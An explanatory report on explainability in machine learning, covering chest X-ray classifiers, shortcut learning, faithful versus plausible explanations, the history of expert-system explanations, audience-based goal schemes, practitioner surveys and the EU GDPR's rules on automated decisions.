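# Explainability in machine learning: its several goals, and what visual explanations can and cannot show

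## What does it mean to explain a model's prediction?

Explainability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand a model or its predictions. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers build these models to flag disease in medical scans, predict whether a borrower will repay a loan and screen job applicants, and the person who receives the output normally gets no reason with it. Researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, try to supply the reasons, but they have developed methods much faster than they have agreed on what a reason should be. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to sort 617 papers on the subject from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77 per cent proposed a new method, and 11 per cent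 formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

When a program marks a chest X-ray as pneumonia, the program's developer, the radiologist looking at the same image, the patient, and the regulator deciding whether hospitals may use the program can all ask why, but they do not mean the same thing by the question.

### From data to a score

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) built a program of this kind, *CheXNet*, a neural network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by factors called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. CheXNet has 121 layers. Engineers decide how many neurons there are and how they connect, but training sets the weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity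 in Machine Learning* (2026) describes training as a search, among all networks with the same layout, for the one whose predictions deviate least on average from the true labels of the examples.

CheXNet's examples came from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The labels were second-hand: software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. For each training image a formula, the loss, measures how far the network's output lies from the label:

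L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the label is pneumonia and 0 if it is not, and p is the network's probability of pneumonia. Without the two factors w, a pneumonia image adds 0.11 to the loss if p is 0.9, and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Because only about 1.2 per cent of the images carry the pneumonia label, the factors make a missed pneumonia add roughly eighty times as much to the loss as an equally bad false alarm. After each batch of 16 images, an optimisation routine shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula does not refer to lungs, so using any pattern of pixels that correlates with the label will lower the loss, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a sign of disease.

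A classifier outputs a score for each class, without a reason for it. CheXNet's basic version has one score, for pneumonia. A second version has fourteen, one per disease, and they need not add up to 1 because a patient can have several diseases at once. The word "pneumonia" on a screen means that the score passed a threshold chosen by a person. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet, tried it at other hospitals, and set their threshold to catch 95 per cent of pneumonia cases. They also found that the relation between the score and the real frequency of pneumonia varied widely when a network trained at one hospital was given images from another, so a score of 0.8 does not always mean an 80 per cent chance.

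A neural network can be fully open to inspection and still be hard to explain. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. After training, anyone with a copy of the network can print all of its millions of weights and recompute every step. Yet Lillicrap and Kording could not say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

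They argue that understanding needs a short description and that some skills have none. Three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing the board game Go well, and any small set leaves out a great deal that matters. Recognising objects in photographs seems to be more like Go. Researchers could not readily compress networks for that task below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot interpret even the compressed versions. Seven years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues write that the field lacks a fundamental understanding of why AI models produce their outputs.

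A full printout of the weights is therefore perfectly accurate but useless to all four people with the X-ray. A usable explanation has to leave out nearly everything, and what it can safely leave out depends on what the person wants to know.

### What there is to explain

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare an explanation to an average. An explanation summarizes a complicated function in a few numbers, much as an average summarizes a large set of data in one. They write it as a mapping F(f, D, x), where f is the model, D is a distribution of data and x is one input. An average is useful because people know which question it answers. Bordt and colleagues argue that many explanations fail this standard because, although the mathematics is clear, nobody has shown how the resulting numbers relate to a question such as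 "should I trust this prediction?" or "is the model relying on something spurious in the image?"

Someone who asks "why?" about the X-ray may want to understand one prediction, the score for this image, or the whole model and what raises its scores in general. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. An explanation of the whole model gives age a single importance for everybody, while explanations of single predictions give age a different importance for each patient. A researcher may instead want to know about a part inside the model, for example what makes one neuron respond.

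The data may also be what needs explaining. Zech and colleagues used X-rays from two hospital systems, where 34.2 per cent of the images from one were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent from the other. This difference in the dataset affected what networks learned from it.

Last, someone may ask why the hospital uses the program at all. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call the answer an institutional explanation, which gives the reasons why a medical professional should rely on the system in practice. They think medical AI needs this kind of explanation, and they doubt that either explaining each decision or reporting good accuracy resolves the concerns of the professionals who use it.

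### Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

There are two ways to explain what a model does. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to the model after training. For example, CheXNet's predictions come with post-hoc heatmaps that colour the areas of the X-ray most indicative of a disease. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few measurements, needs no separate method because it is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. Post-hoc methods are so common because nobody knows how to build interpretable equivalents of many modern models.

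Even a simple, fully transparent model can be misread. Haufe and colleagues give an example with two measurements, in which x₁ equals the quantity of interest, y, minus a disturbance, and x₂ measures only the disturbance. The best model is the sum x₁ + x₂, which recovers y exactly. Both measurements get a weight of 1, although x₂ by itself carries no information about y. The same can happen with age in medicine. If a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age, and normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who looked at the weight on age and concluded that the disease is associated with age would be wrong.

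### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an experiment with chest X-rays shows. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on a public set of questions about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On new questions from the same set, it outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average by exploiting cues in the wording and structure of the questions. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to the images, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. These could not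 be faithful, because the model had never received an image.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because a person who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model. If a heatmap highlights the cloudy patch that a radiologist has just noticed, it fits the radiologist's expectations but may not fit the network. They propose testing explanations against the model's behaviour and treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation much shorter than the model loses information, and some inputs will reveal the loss. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that faithfulness is not enough either, since an explanation can be correct but too coarse to help. One example is the explanation "the score depends on the pixels".

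### Four people and one X-ray

| Who asks | The question | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the score depend on signs of disease, or on something else that happens to go with the label? | The model and its training data |
| Radiologist | What in this image raised the score, and should it change my reading? | One prediction |
| Patient | Do I have pneumonia, how sure is anyone, and who can check? | The diagnosis, and the decision to use the program |
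| Regulator | For which patients does the program fail, and how often? | The whole model in use |

The developer has good reason to be suspicious. Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from two hospital systems and measured how well it ranked pneumonia cases above the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking patients from the first two systems only by which system they came from scored 0.861. A network could do something similar, because another one they trained identified the source of 99.95 per cent of the images from one system.

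They then assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on patients from the two systems. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better on the two systems' patients but not in Indiana. The hospital had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not for the reason the designer intended. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a larger drop, with models losing half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. A developer needs many images from several places to find such a fault, since an explanation of one patient's score will not reveal it.

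Clinicians may need different explanations depending on their role and experience. *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who send patients for X-rays. It concluded that radiologists need more explanation of the analysis itself, while referring physicians need more justification, meaning information from outside the image that supports the result. Clinicians at the workshops behind *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) cared less about how a model works than about the data and clinical considerations that went into it. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo, 2021) followed a start-up that was building a chest X-ray tool for COVID-19. The start-up's product owner expected radiologists to want a quick severity score, but thought junior doctors in an emergency department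 might want help finding the abnormality.

Much less is known about the patient. Gerlings and colleagues list patients' concerns, but they interviewed only the company's staff. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that designing for the clinician, who makes the decision, can leave out the patient, whom it affects most. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline*, suggest showing patients that the model's labels agree with those of human experts on other X-rays. That might reassure patients about the program, but it doesn't show whether the program is right about their own X-ray. It also wouldn't help patients much to learn what would have to change for the score to fall. A refused borrower can sometimes act on such an answer, but, as Haufe and colleagues point out, changing what the model measures need not change a patient's illness.

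Regulators at the 2025 workshops wanted to know about bias and which subgroups of patients a model performs poorly for, not only its overall performance. Accuracy alone can mislead. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer typed questions about X-rays. On one set of questions, a model that received no image scored 91.8 per cent because the finding was present in every case and the model nearly always answered yes. Four systems did use the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the opposite answer was right.

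Suppose the hospital gives all four people the same heatmap. If it is faithful, it is relevant to the radiologist's question. The developer cannot tell from it whether the network recognises hospitals, although a pattern across many heatmaps might raise the suspicion. It gives the regulator no error rates and the patient no second opinion. A table of error rates would suit the regulator but give the radiologist no information about the image on the screen. Haufe and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a regulator, a physician and a developer with different concerns: "No single explanation can be the answer to all three questions." The hospital could put everything into one file, but the file would contain several explanations, and each reader would still have to find the right one.

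We should ask of any explanation which question it answers and whether that is the question this person has. We still need to establish how researchers came to see explainability as several goals, what different audiences want and can demand by law, and whether the same explanation really can be good for one person and poor for another. The most common explanations are pictures, which people easily find plausible. For these, we need to ask more concretely what a heatmap, a synthetic image or a plot computes, what it reveals or misses about the model, and whether people do any better with it than without it.

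## How did explainability come to be treated as several goals?

Researchers have listed separate reasons for wanting explanations since the 1970s, when they were building expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules from human specialists. An expert system does not learn from data, and the reasons for its advice already exist in a readable form, so its builders could concentrate on which reasons to show, to whom and for what purpose.

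### Asking a program "why" and "how"

MYCIN was a Stanford expert system that identified the bacteria causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. Under one of its rules, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, scored 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. To identify an organism, MYCIN searched for rules that could identify it, then checked whether their conditions were met by using other rules or prompting the doctor for information.

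*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984), the MYCIN team's retrospective, traces the program's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a command that displayed, in Lisp, the rule behind the program's current question. The team realised that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the question. By 1975 Randall Davis had turned the command into one called WHY and added another called HOW.

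*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, is a revised version of a 1977 paper and reproduces part of a consultation with the program MYCIN. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints what it has established so far (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) and the rule it is trying to apply. Under that rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to a family called Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN explains that it is trying to find the family in order to identify the organism. The doctor can also use HOW to ask how MYCIN established something. It cites another rule for the organism's oxygen needs and prints "You said so." for the stain. MYCIN answers these questions using a tree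 of goals and subgoals that it records during the consultation, moving up the tree for WHY and down it for HOW.

These explanations were faithful, since the program showed the rules it had used, but they often failed the people who asked for them. Students needed to know why a rule was true, and the rules did not contain that information. The team also found that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what the program had recorded about the patient and what had come up earlier. Their retrospective gives five overlapping reasons for explaining: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They included persuasion because doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice.

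Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), described the students' difficulty in general terms. A program that translates its own code into English can describe what it did but can't justify it, because the programmer needs the justifying knowledge only while writing the program and leaves it out of the code. A record of the program's steps might satisfy a specialist who already knows the medicine behind them, but a student would learn little from it.

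Ten years later Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed nine requirements. The first is fidelity, which this report calls faithfulness. The program has to build the explanation from the same knowledge it uses to solve the problem, because text that a programmer wrote in advance may stop matching the program as it changes. Several other requirements concern the user, such as answering follow-up questions, offering a different explanation if the first one fails, and taking account of the user's knowledge and goals. In their example, a program that advises on Lisp code recommends replacing one command with a more general one. Its record of the user shows that the term "generalized variable" will be unfamiliar, so the program adds a definition. Swartout and Moore (1993), in *Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems*, gave a shorter list: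 fidelity, understandability, sufficiency (having enough knowledge to answer the questions users ask), low construction effort and efficiency.

The MYCIN team listed purposes of explanation, whereas these later lists mostly describe qualities of explanations. Even if an explanation facility scored well on all nine of Moore and Paris's requirements, it could still be unclear whether its explanations should help people find bugs or accept advice.

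### When the aims conflict

Recommender systems suggest films, books or products, and their explanations can have aims that openly conflict. Tintarev and Masthoff (2007), in *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems*, identified seven possible advantages of explaining a recommendation. They later defined these as aims in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012):

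| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system arrives at its recommendations |
| Scrutability | Let users point out the system's mistakes |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Lead users to choices that suit them |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy the item |
| Efficiency | Speed up users' decisions |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use |

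A system might recommend a film because people with similar tastes liked it, and explain the recommendation by calling the film a funny comedy. That explanation could help someone choose well without showing how the system works. An explanation that persuades people to buy may lead them to buy things they don't like.

Tintarev and Masthoff measured effectiveness with a method from earlier research. A person reads the explanation, rates the film, watches it, and rates it again. The smaller the difference between the ratings, the more effective the explanation. An explanation that was only persuasive would raise the first rating above the second. In four studies with films and cameras, personalised explanations, which mentioned the features each person cared about, were less effective, contrary to the researchers' expectations. People may still have found them more satisfying, so judging the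 explanations only by whether people liked them could have led to choosing the less effective ones.

### Lipton's five motives

By the mid-2010s most interest had moved to learned models, which have no written rules to print. Many researchers used "interpretability" for roughly what this report calls explainability, and often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded from the literature that the word covered several ideas. He reasoned that the usual measures of a model need only its predictions and the correct answers, so people who still ask for an interpretation must want something those measures leave out.

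He found five such things in the literature. Many papers said that people need explanations in order to trust a model. But if trust is confidence that the model will perform well, good test results should be enough. People may instead care about which cases a model gets wrong. If it fails only where humans also fail, people lose nothing by relying on it, but if it makes mistakes that humans would avoid, someone should keep watching it.

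Other researchers wanted to learn about causes in the world. Models learn only associations, but Lipton thought that interpreting them might at least suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. Another motive was informativeness, or giving human decision-makers useful information, for example by showing a doctor similar past cases.

Transferability is whether a model will still work when conditions change. His clearest example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, who did die less often in the data because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would get less treatment and the prediction would stop being true, a danger that checking the model's accuracy on past patients would not reveal.

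The remaining motive was fair and ethical decision-making. Lipton noted that European rules proposed at the time would let people contest automated decisions. An explanation could help them only if it made testable claims and the decision could be changed when those claims were proved false. He found little about this in published research.

Lipton also distinguished three kinds of transparency. A person might be able to work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, understand each part separately, or know that the training procedure will reliably reach a single solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A weighted sum of thousands of measurements is too big to hold in mind, and he argued that a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can mislead, since the association between vaccination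 and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton therefore asked researchers who call a model interpretable to state which meaning they intend, and those who offer post-hoc explanations to specify an objective and show that the explanations meet it.

### Three ways to test an explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. For example, an engineer cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a bank may want a fair model without being able to define every kind of unfairness. People don't need explanations from machines that sort letters by postal code, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that a system works.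 Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A radar system's estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is, and an explanation adds nothing to the calculation.

They then proposed three levels of evaluation.

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. To test explanations for a diagnostic program, researchers would have doctors make diagnoses with them.
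- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks, often with members of the public. Participants might see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers choose a measurable stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions, and calculate it.

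The less demanding levels of evaluation depend on the more demanding ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy measure most appropriate when experiments with people have already shown that it tracks something useful.

Lipton wanted researchers to choose a definition, but Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to discover from data how many kinds of explanation people need. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's measured success in each cell. Statistical analysis could then group tasks with similar needs. They guessed that preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media might belong in the same group, since both involve a quick decision about a single case. A scientist studying a large biological dataset, by contrast, has hours or days and wants general patterns. On this view, the task and the time available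 may matter as much as the person's profession. They acknowledged that filling the table would take a lot of work, because each cell would require an experiment in a real application.

### "Given an audience"

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 publications and defined explainability relative to an audience. They started from a dictionary definition of an explanation as details or reasons that make something clear. The audience determines which details are worth giving and whether they make anything clear. Their definition therefore opens with the words "Given an audience", and it calls an AI system explainable if the details or reasons it produces make its functioning clear to that audience.

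They also matched nine goals from the literature with the audiences they took to be most concerned.

| Goal | What people want to know or do | Main audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Will the model act as intended? | Domain experts, people affected by decisions |
| Causality | Which relationships in the data might be causal? | Domain experts, managers, regulators |
| Transferability | What are the model's limits, and can it be reused? | Domain experts, data scientists |
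| Informativeness | What is the model doing, and how does that bear on a decision? | Everyone |
| Confidence | Is the model stable and reliable? | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |
| Fairness | Is there bias in the model or its data? | People affected by decisions, regulators |
| Accessibility | Can non-specialists help to improve the model? | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions |
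| Interactivity | Can users adjust the model and respond to it? | Domain experts, people affected by decisions |
| Privacy awareness | What might the model reveal about people? | People affected by decisions, regulators |

Causality, transferability and informativeness have the same names in Lipton's list, and trustworthiness and fairness correspond closely to his other two motives. The goals added to his list mostly concern people who use a model or are affected by its decisions. Researchers had not given all the goals equal attention. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite nine works for trustworthiness, which many authors call the main aim of explaining, only one for privacy, and far more that try to extract information about a model's inner workings.

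The table summarizes researchers' aims, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues did not ask managers or patients what they wanted. Their definition makes explainability depend on whether an audience finds the model's functioning clear, but not on whether the audience has understood it correctly. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could seem perfectly clear. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe an explanation as an accurate proxy for the decision-maker, but a reader has to combine the two passages to rule out unfaithful explanations.

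### Roles, questions and wishes

A year earlier, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, had sorted people by their role in relation to a particular system. Creators build or own it, operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people the decisions affect, data-subjects are those whose personal data went into training, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can have several roles. For the chest X-ray program, this scheme includes the thousands of earlier patients whose X-rays trained it, a group missing from a list of developer, radiologist, patient and regulator. They might ask what the program has retained about them.

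In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), the philosopher Zednik matched the roles with questions, borrowing from the way cognitive scientists explain the mind. Operators mainly ask what the system does, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. People affected by a decision ask why, which Zednik takes to mean which features of the world the system is responding to. Creators also ask how the system computes its outputs and where in the system a particular step takes place, because they may have to repair it. A correct answer about where a step takes place could still be useless to someone who was refused a loan.

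Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What do we want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed the literature on the wishes of users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In their account of how explanations are supposed to help, a method produces information, the information helps someone understand the system, and that understanding helps to satisfy a wish. Any of these steps can fail. They also pointed out that a wish such as fairness has two parts, since people want the system to be fair and want to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation can directly serve only the second, and somebody still has to change an unfair system.

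*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts the explanations themselves into four types. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms. Explication-explanations make an output understandable, and expectation-explanations give stable generalisations about how the model behaves. Role-explanations justify using the model in its social setting, much like the institutional explanations that Theunissen and Browning want for medicine. Yao keeps all four because each identifies a different place where someone could intervene. For example, an engineer can alter a mechanism, and a hospital board can stop using the program.

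These schemes do not fully agree. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would class a radiologist who uses a program to read scans and also audits it as a domain expert in both tasks. In Tomsett's scheme the radiologist has two roles, and under Yao's, the radiologist may need two different explanations. Most of the schemes include trust as a goal, although Lipton doubted that trust always requires an explanation. The schemes also differ over which models need explaining. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class a weighted sum as transparent but add that non-experts may still need a picture of it, whereas Lipton denied that such models are inherently interpretable. In all of the schemes, however, whether an explanation is good depends on its purpose.

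### One definition or many?

Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, argue that a single definition of explainability is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage. They draw on a theory from the sociology of technology that different social groups attach different meanings to a new technology until they settle on one. Developers, users and regulators are still working out what they need from explanations. If researchers imposed a standard now, it would probably reflect the needs of whichever group wrote it, and it could discourage work on other groups' needs. Ehsan and Riedl think the field can make progress without waiting for agreement.

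Other researchers worry that without stated goals, results won't build on one another. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that feature attribution, which scores each part of an input for its importance, has no agreed formal definition. When two attribution methods disagree about the same prediction, nobody can say which is wrong. Tests of faithfulness have the same problem. They measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another, and researchers then argue about whether it is faithful at all. Bordt and colleagues criticise the missing link to people's questions, which is part of the same problem. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends that anyone who proposes a method specify a task it improves and a model of how people will use it.

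The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Moshkovitz and colleagues want each paper to define its problem well enough to show what it explains and to whom, and they accept that the definition need not be purely mathematical. A field can have many such definitions, as Ehsan and Riedl would like, as long as each paper states its own. The two sides do differ over the long-term aim, since Moshkovitz and colleagues still call a formal definition of explanation the "holy grail".

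Counterfactual explanations have a clear objective, which is to identify the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction, such as the extra income a refused borrower would need for approval. Anyone can check whether a proposed change alters the prediction and whether a smaller one would do. But even an accurate counterfactual is useless to someone who cannot make the change, such as a borrower who would need to be younger.

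### How far practice has followed

The debate seems to have had a limited effect on research. In the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, new methods far outnumbered formal definitions. While 56 per cent of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, only 11 per cent included a user study. Most evaluation therefore seems to take place at the level where Doshi-Velez and Kim use no people, often without the human experiments that would show whether the measurements matter. In a separate survey of 34 practitioners for the same paper, 44 per cent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) make a similar complaint about computer vision in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, arguing that researchers have built and compared methods for more than a decade but have hardly asked whether the models themselves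 are becoming more interpretable.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, producing methods before deciding what they should achieve. They want researchers to define the objective, specify the properties an explanation needs for it, test the explanation with the people who will use it, and work out what those people can then do. For example, a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist has already seen on a mammogram may be faithful but not complete enough for the decision, because it contains nothing about risk factors or what to do next.

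Some researchers might think explainability is too immature for foundations, since many existing methods are misleading and it would be better to discard them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations need not be theorems about today's methods, and that clear goals and tests would apply to future methods as well. Others might prefer quick, practical results to theory that takes years. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that new methods can be useful in the short term, but expect a better understanding of the basics to reduce the effort wasted on unproductive approaches.

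The objection from history is harder to dismiss: engineers developed deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, largely by trial and error, and explainability might develop the same way. Theory still lags behind practice in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a reliable measure of progress, because predictions on shared tests kept getting better, while explainability has no equivalent. This seems right for now, but it supports building good tests more directly than it supports agreeing on definitions. A few well-chosen tasks with human participants might provide the missing measure before anyone settles what an explanation is.

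The survey behind these claims has limits. Srinivas writes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that he and his co-authors had noticed the surplus of new methods before they ran the survey. They searched abstracts for four words related to "explainable" and "interpretable", then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper. The questions were about what each paper claimed, so the 56 per cent includes any paper that claimed to test faithfulness, even if it did so badly. The question about definitions asked for a mathematical one, so a paper that stated a precise goal in plain words would have counted as having no definition.

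Of the more than 12,000 answers, 25 were checked by hand, and 88 per cent of those matched the human judgement. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 70 and 96 per cent. Errors matter most for the small figures. Even if no paper had a formal definition, a language model that wrongly answered yes for one in ten papers would report about 10 per cent, close to the 11 per cent it did report. The results were similar across six conference editions, which makes random error a less likely explanation but does not rule out a consistent mistake by the language model.

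Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods that promise to help particular people, and they exempt research on a model's internals that aims at scientific understanding. The survey counted both kinds of work among the 77 per cent of papers that proposed new methods. The language model classified half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations.

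Among 79 papers from a 2025 computer-vision conference and 108 from a 2025 language-processing conference, formal definitions were even rarer than at the machine-learning conferences, but user studies were nearly twice as common, at 19 and 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent. The comparison did not include conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers test explanations on people more often, so the 11 per cent probably understates how much testing with people goes on outside machine-learning conferences.

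## What do different audiences ask for, in practice and in law?

Most lists of goals for explainability come from research papers. Researchers have also interviewed and surveyed people who work with machine learning models, and lawmakers have decided who can demand an explanation and from whom. Engineers seem to receive most of the explanations that organisations produce, whereas European law gives the people affected by a decision a right to an explanation.

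### What builders use explanations for

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt and colleagues held two sets of interviews. In the first, of around twenty interviews, data scientists at technology and finance organisations described what they hoped to get from explanations, which they did not yet use. In the second, roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations described who received explanations and how the organisations evaluated them. Most of the explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, and few reached the people affected by the predictions.

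Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Each described a recent project that used an explanation method, and could give several goals for using it. Twenty (58.8 per cent) wanted to understand patterns in data, and the same number wanted to increase trust. Eighteen (52.9 per cent) were debugging a model. Only three (8.8 per cent) mentioned complying with regulations.

With so few people, the order of the first three goals means little. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share for trust could be anywhere between about 42 and 74 per cent. The gap between these goals and compliance is too wide to be due to chance, but it may reflect who answered. Compliance officers at banks would probably have answered differently.

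Twenty-four of the 34 people had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen had picked their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Nearly half did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The most common check, which 15 people reported, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. Eight had assumed faithfulness or had not evaluated it at all, and only four had run a user study.

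Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that an earlier study found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a similar mix of goals in interviews about programs that process language. Interviewees commonly wanted to know why a model made certain predictions so that they could win users' trust. Others were debugging a model, extracting knowledge from it or complying with regulations.

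When people who build models name trust as a goal of explanation, they usually mean someone else's trust. An engineer who debugs with a misleading explanation has a fair chance of noticing that it's wrong, because the fix won't work, but a customer who comes to trust a model because of one may never find out.

### What hospital staff want to know

Gerlings and colleagues followed the start-up with the COVID-19 X-ray tool while it was developing a system to help sort patients for intensive care. They found that people asked for explanations because of particular worries. The developers, medical experts, decision-makers and wider audience had different worries, so an explanation designed for a generic user would have left most of them unaddressed.

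Duke University's hospital uses a program called Sepsis Watch to warn staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death. Its developers, Sendak and colleagues, described the project in 2020 in *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"*. The clinicians cared more about how the developers had validated the model than about why it had flagged a particular patient. The developers therefore worked with clinicians to define the problem, left the medical judgement to them, and kept collecting their feedback after the launch, instead of relying on explanations of each warning.

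This evidence comes from one hospital, and the people who reported it had built the tool. It also differs from the survey behind *CheXplain*, in which radiologists wanted more explanation of the analysis itself. Part of the difference may come from the task. A radiologist can compare a highlighted patch with the image on the screen, but a doctor has nothing similar to look at when a risk score combines many measurements over several hours. In both cases, clinicians said what they wanted, but only trials can establish whether getting it improves their decisions.

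The Duke clinicians were asking for something close to an institutional explanation, which gives reasons for relying on the system as a whole. Theunissen and Browning argue that the two usual alternatives, accuracy figures and post-hoc explanations, depend on it. An accuracy figure means little to a doctor who doesn't know which patients the developers tested the system on or what they counted as an error. A post-hoc explanation of one prediction is hard to use if the doctor doesn't know when the explanation method is reliable. Theunissen and Browning want the institutions that design and deploy a system to disclose the assumptions built into it, choose measures of accuracy together with the people who will use it, and set up audits to catch bias and failures.

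For the chest X-ray program, an institutional explanation might cover where the training labels came from, how the hospital chose its threshold, how accurate the program was elsewhere, and who reviews its mistakes. This would help the radiologist decide how much weight to give the score in general, but it would not show whether today's patient is an exception. Its reliability would also depend on the hospital's honesty and record-keeping.

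### A refused phone contract

People affected by a decision rarely take part in developing the system, so their main way to get an explanation is to demand one by law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

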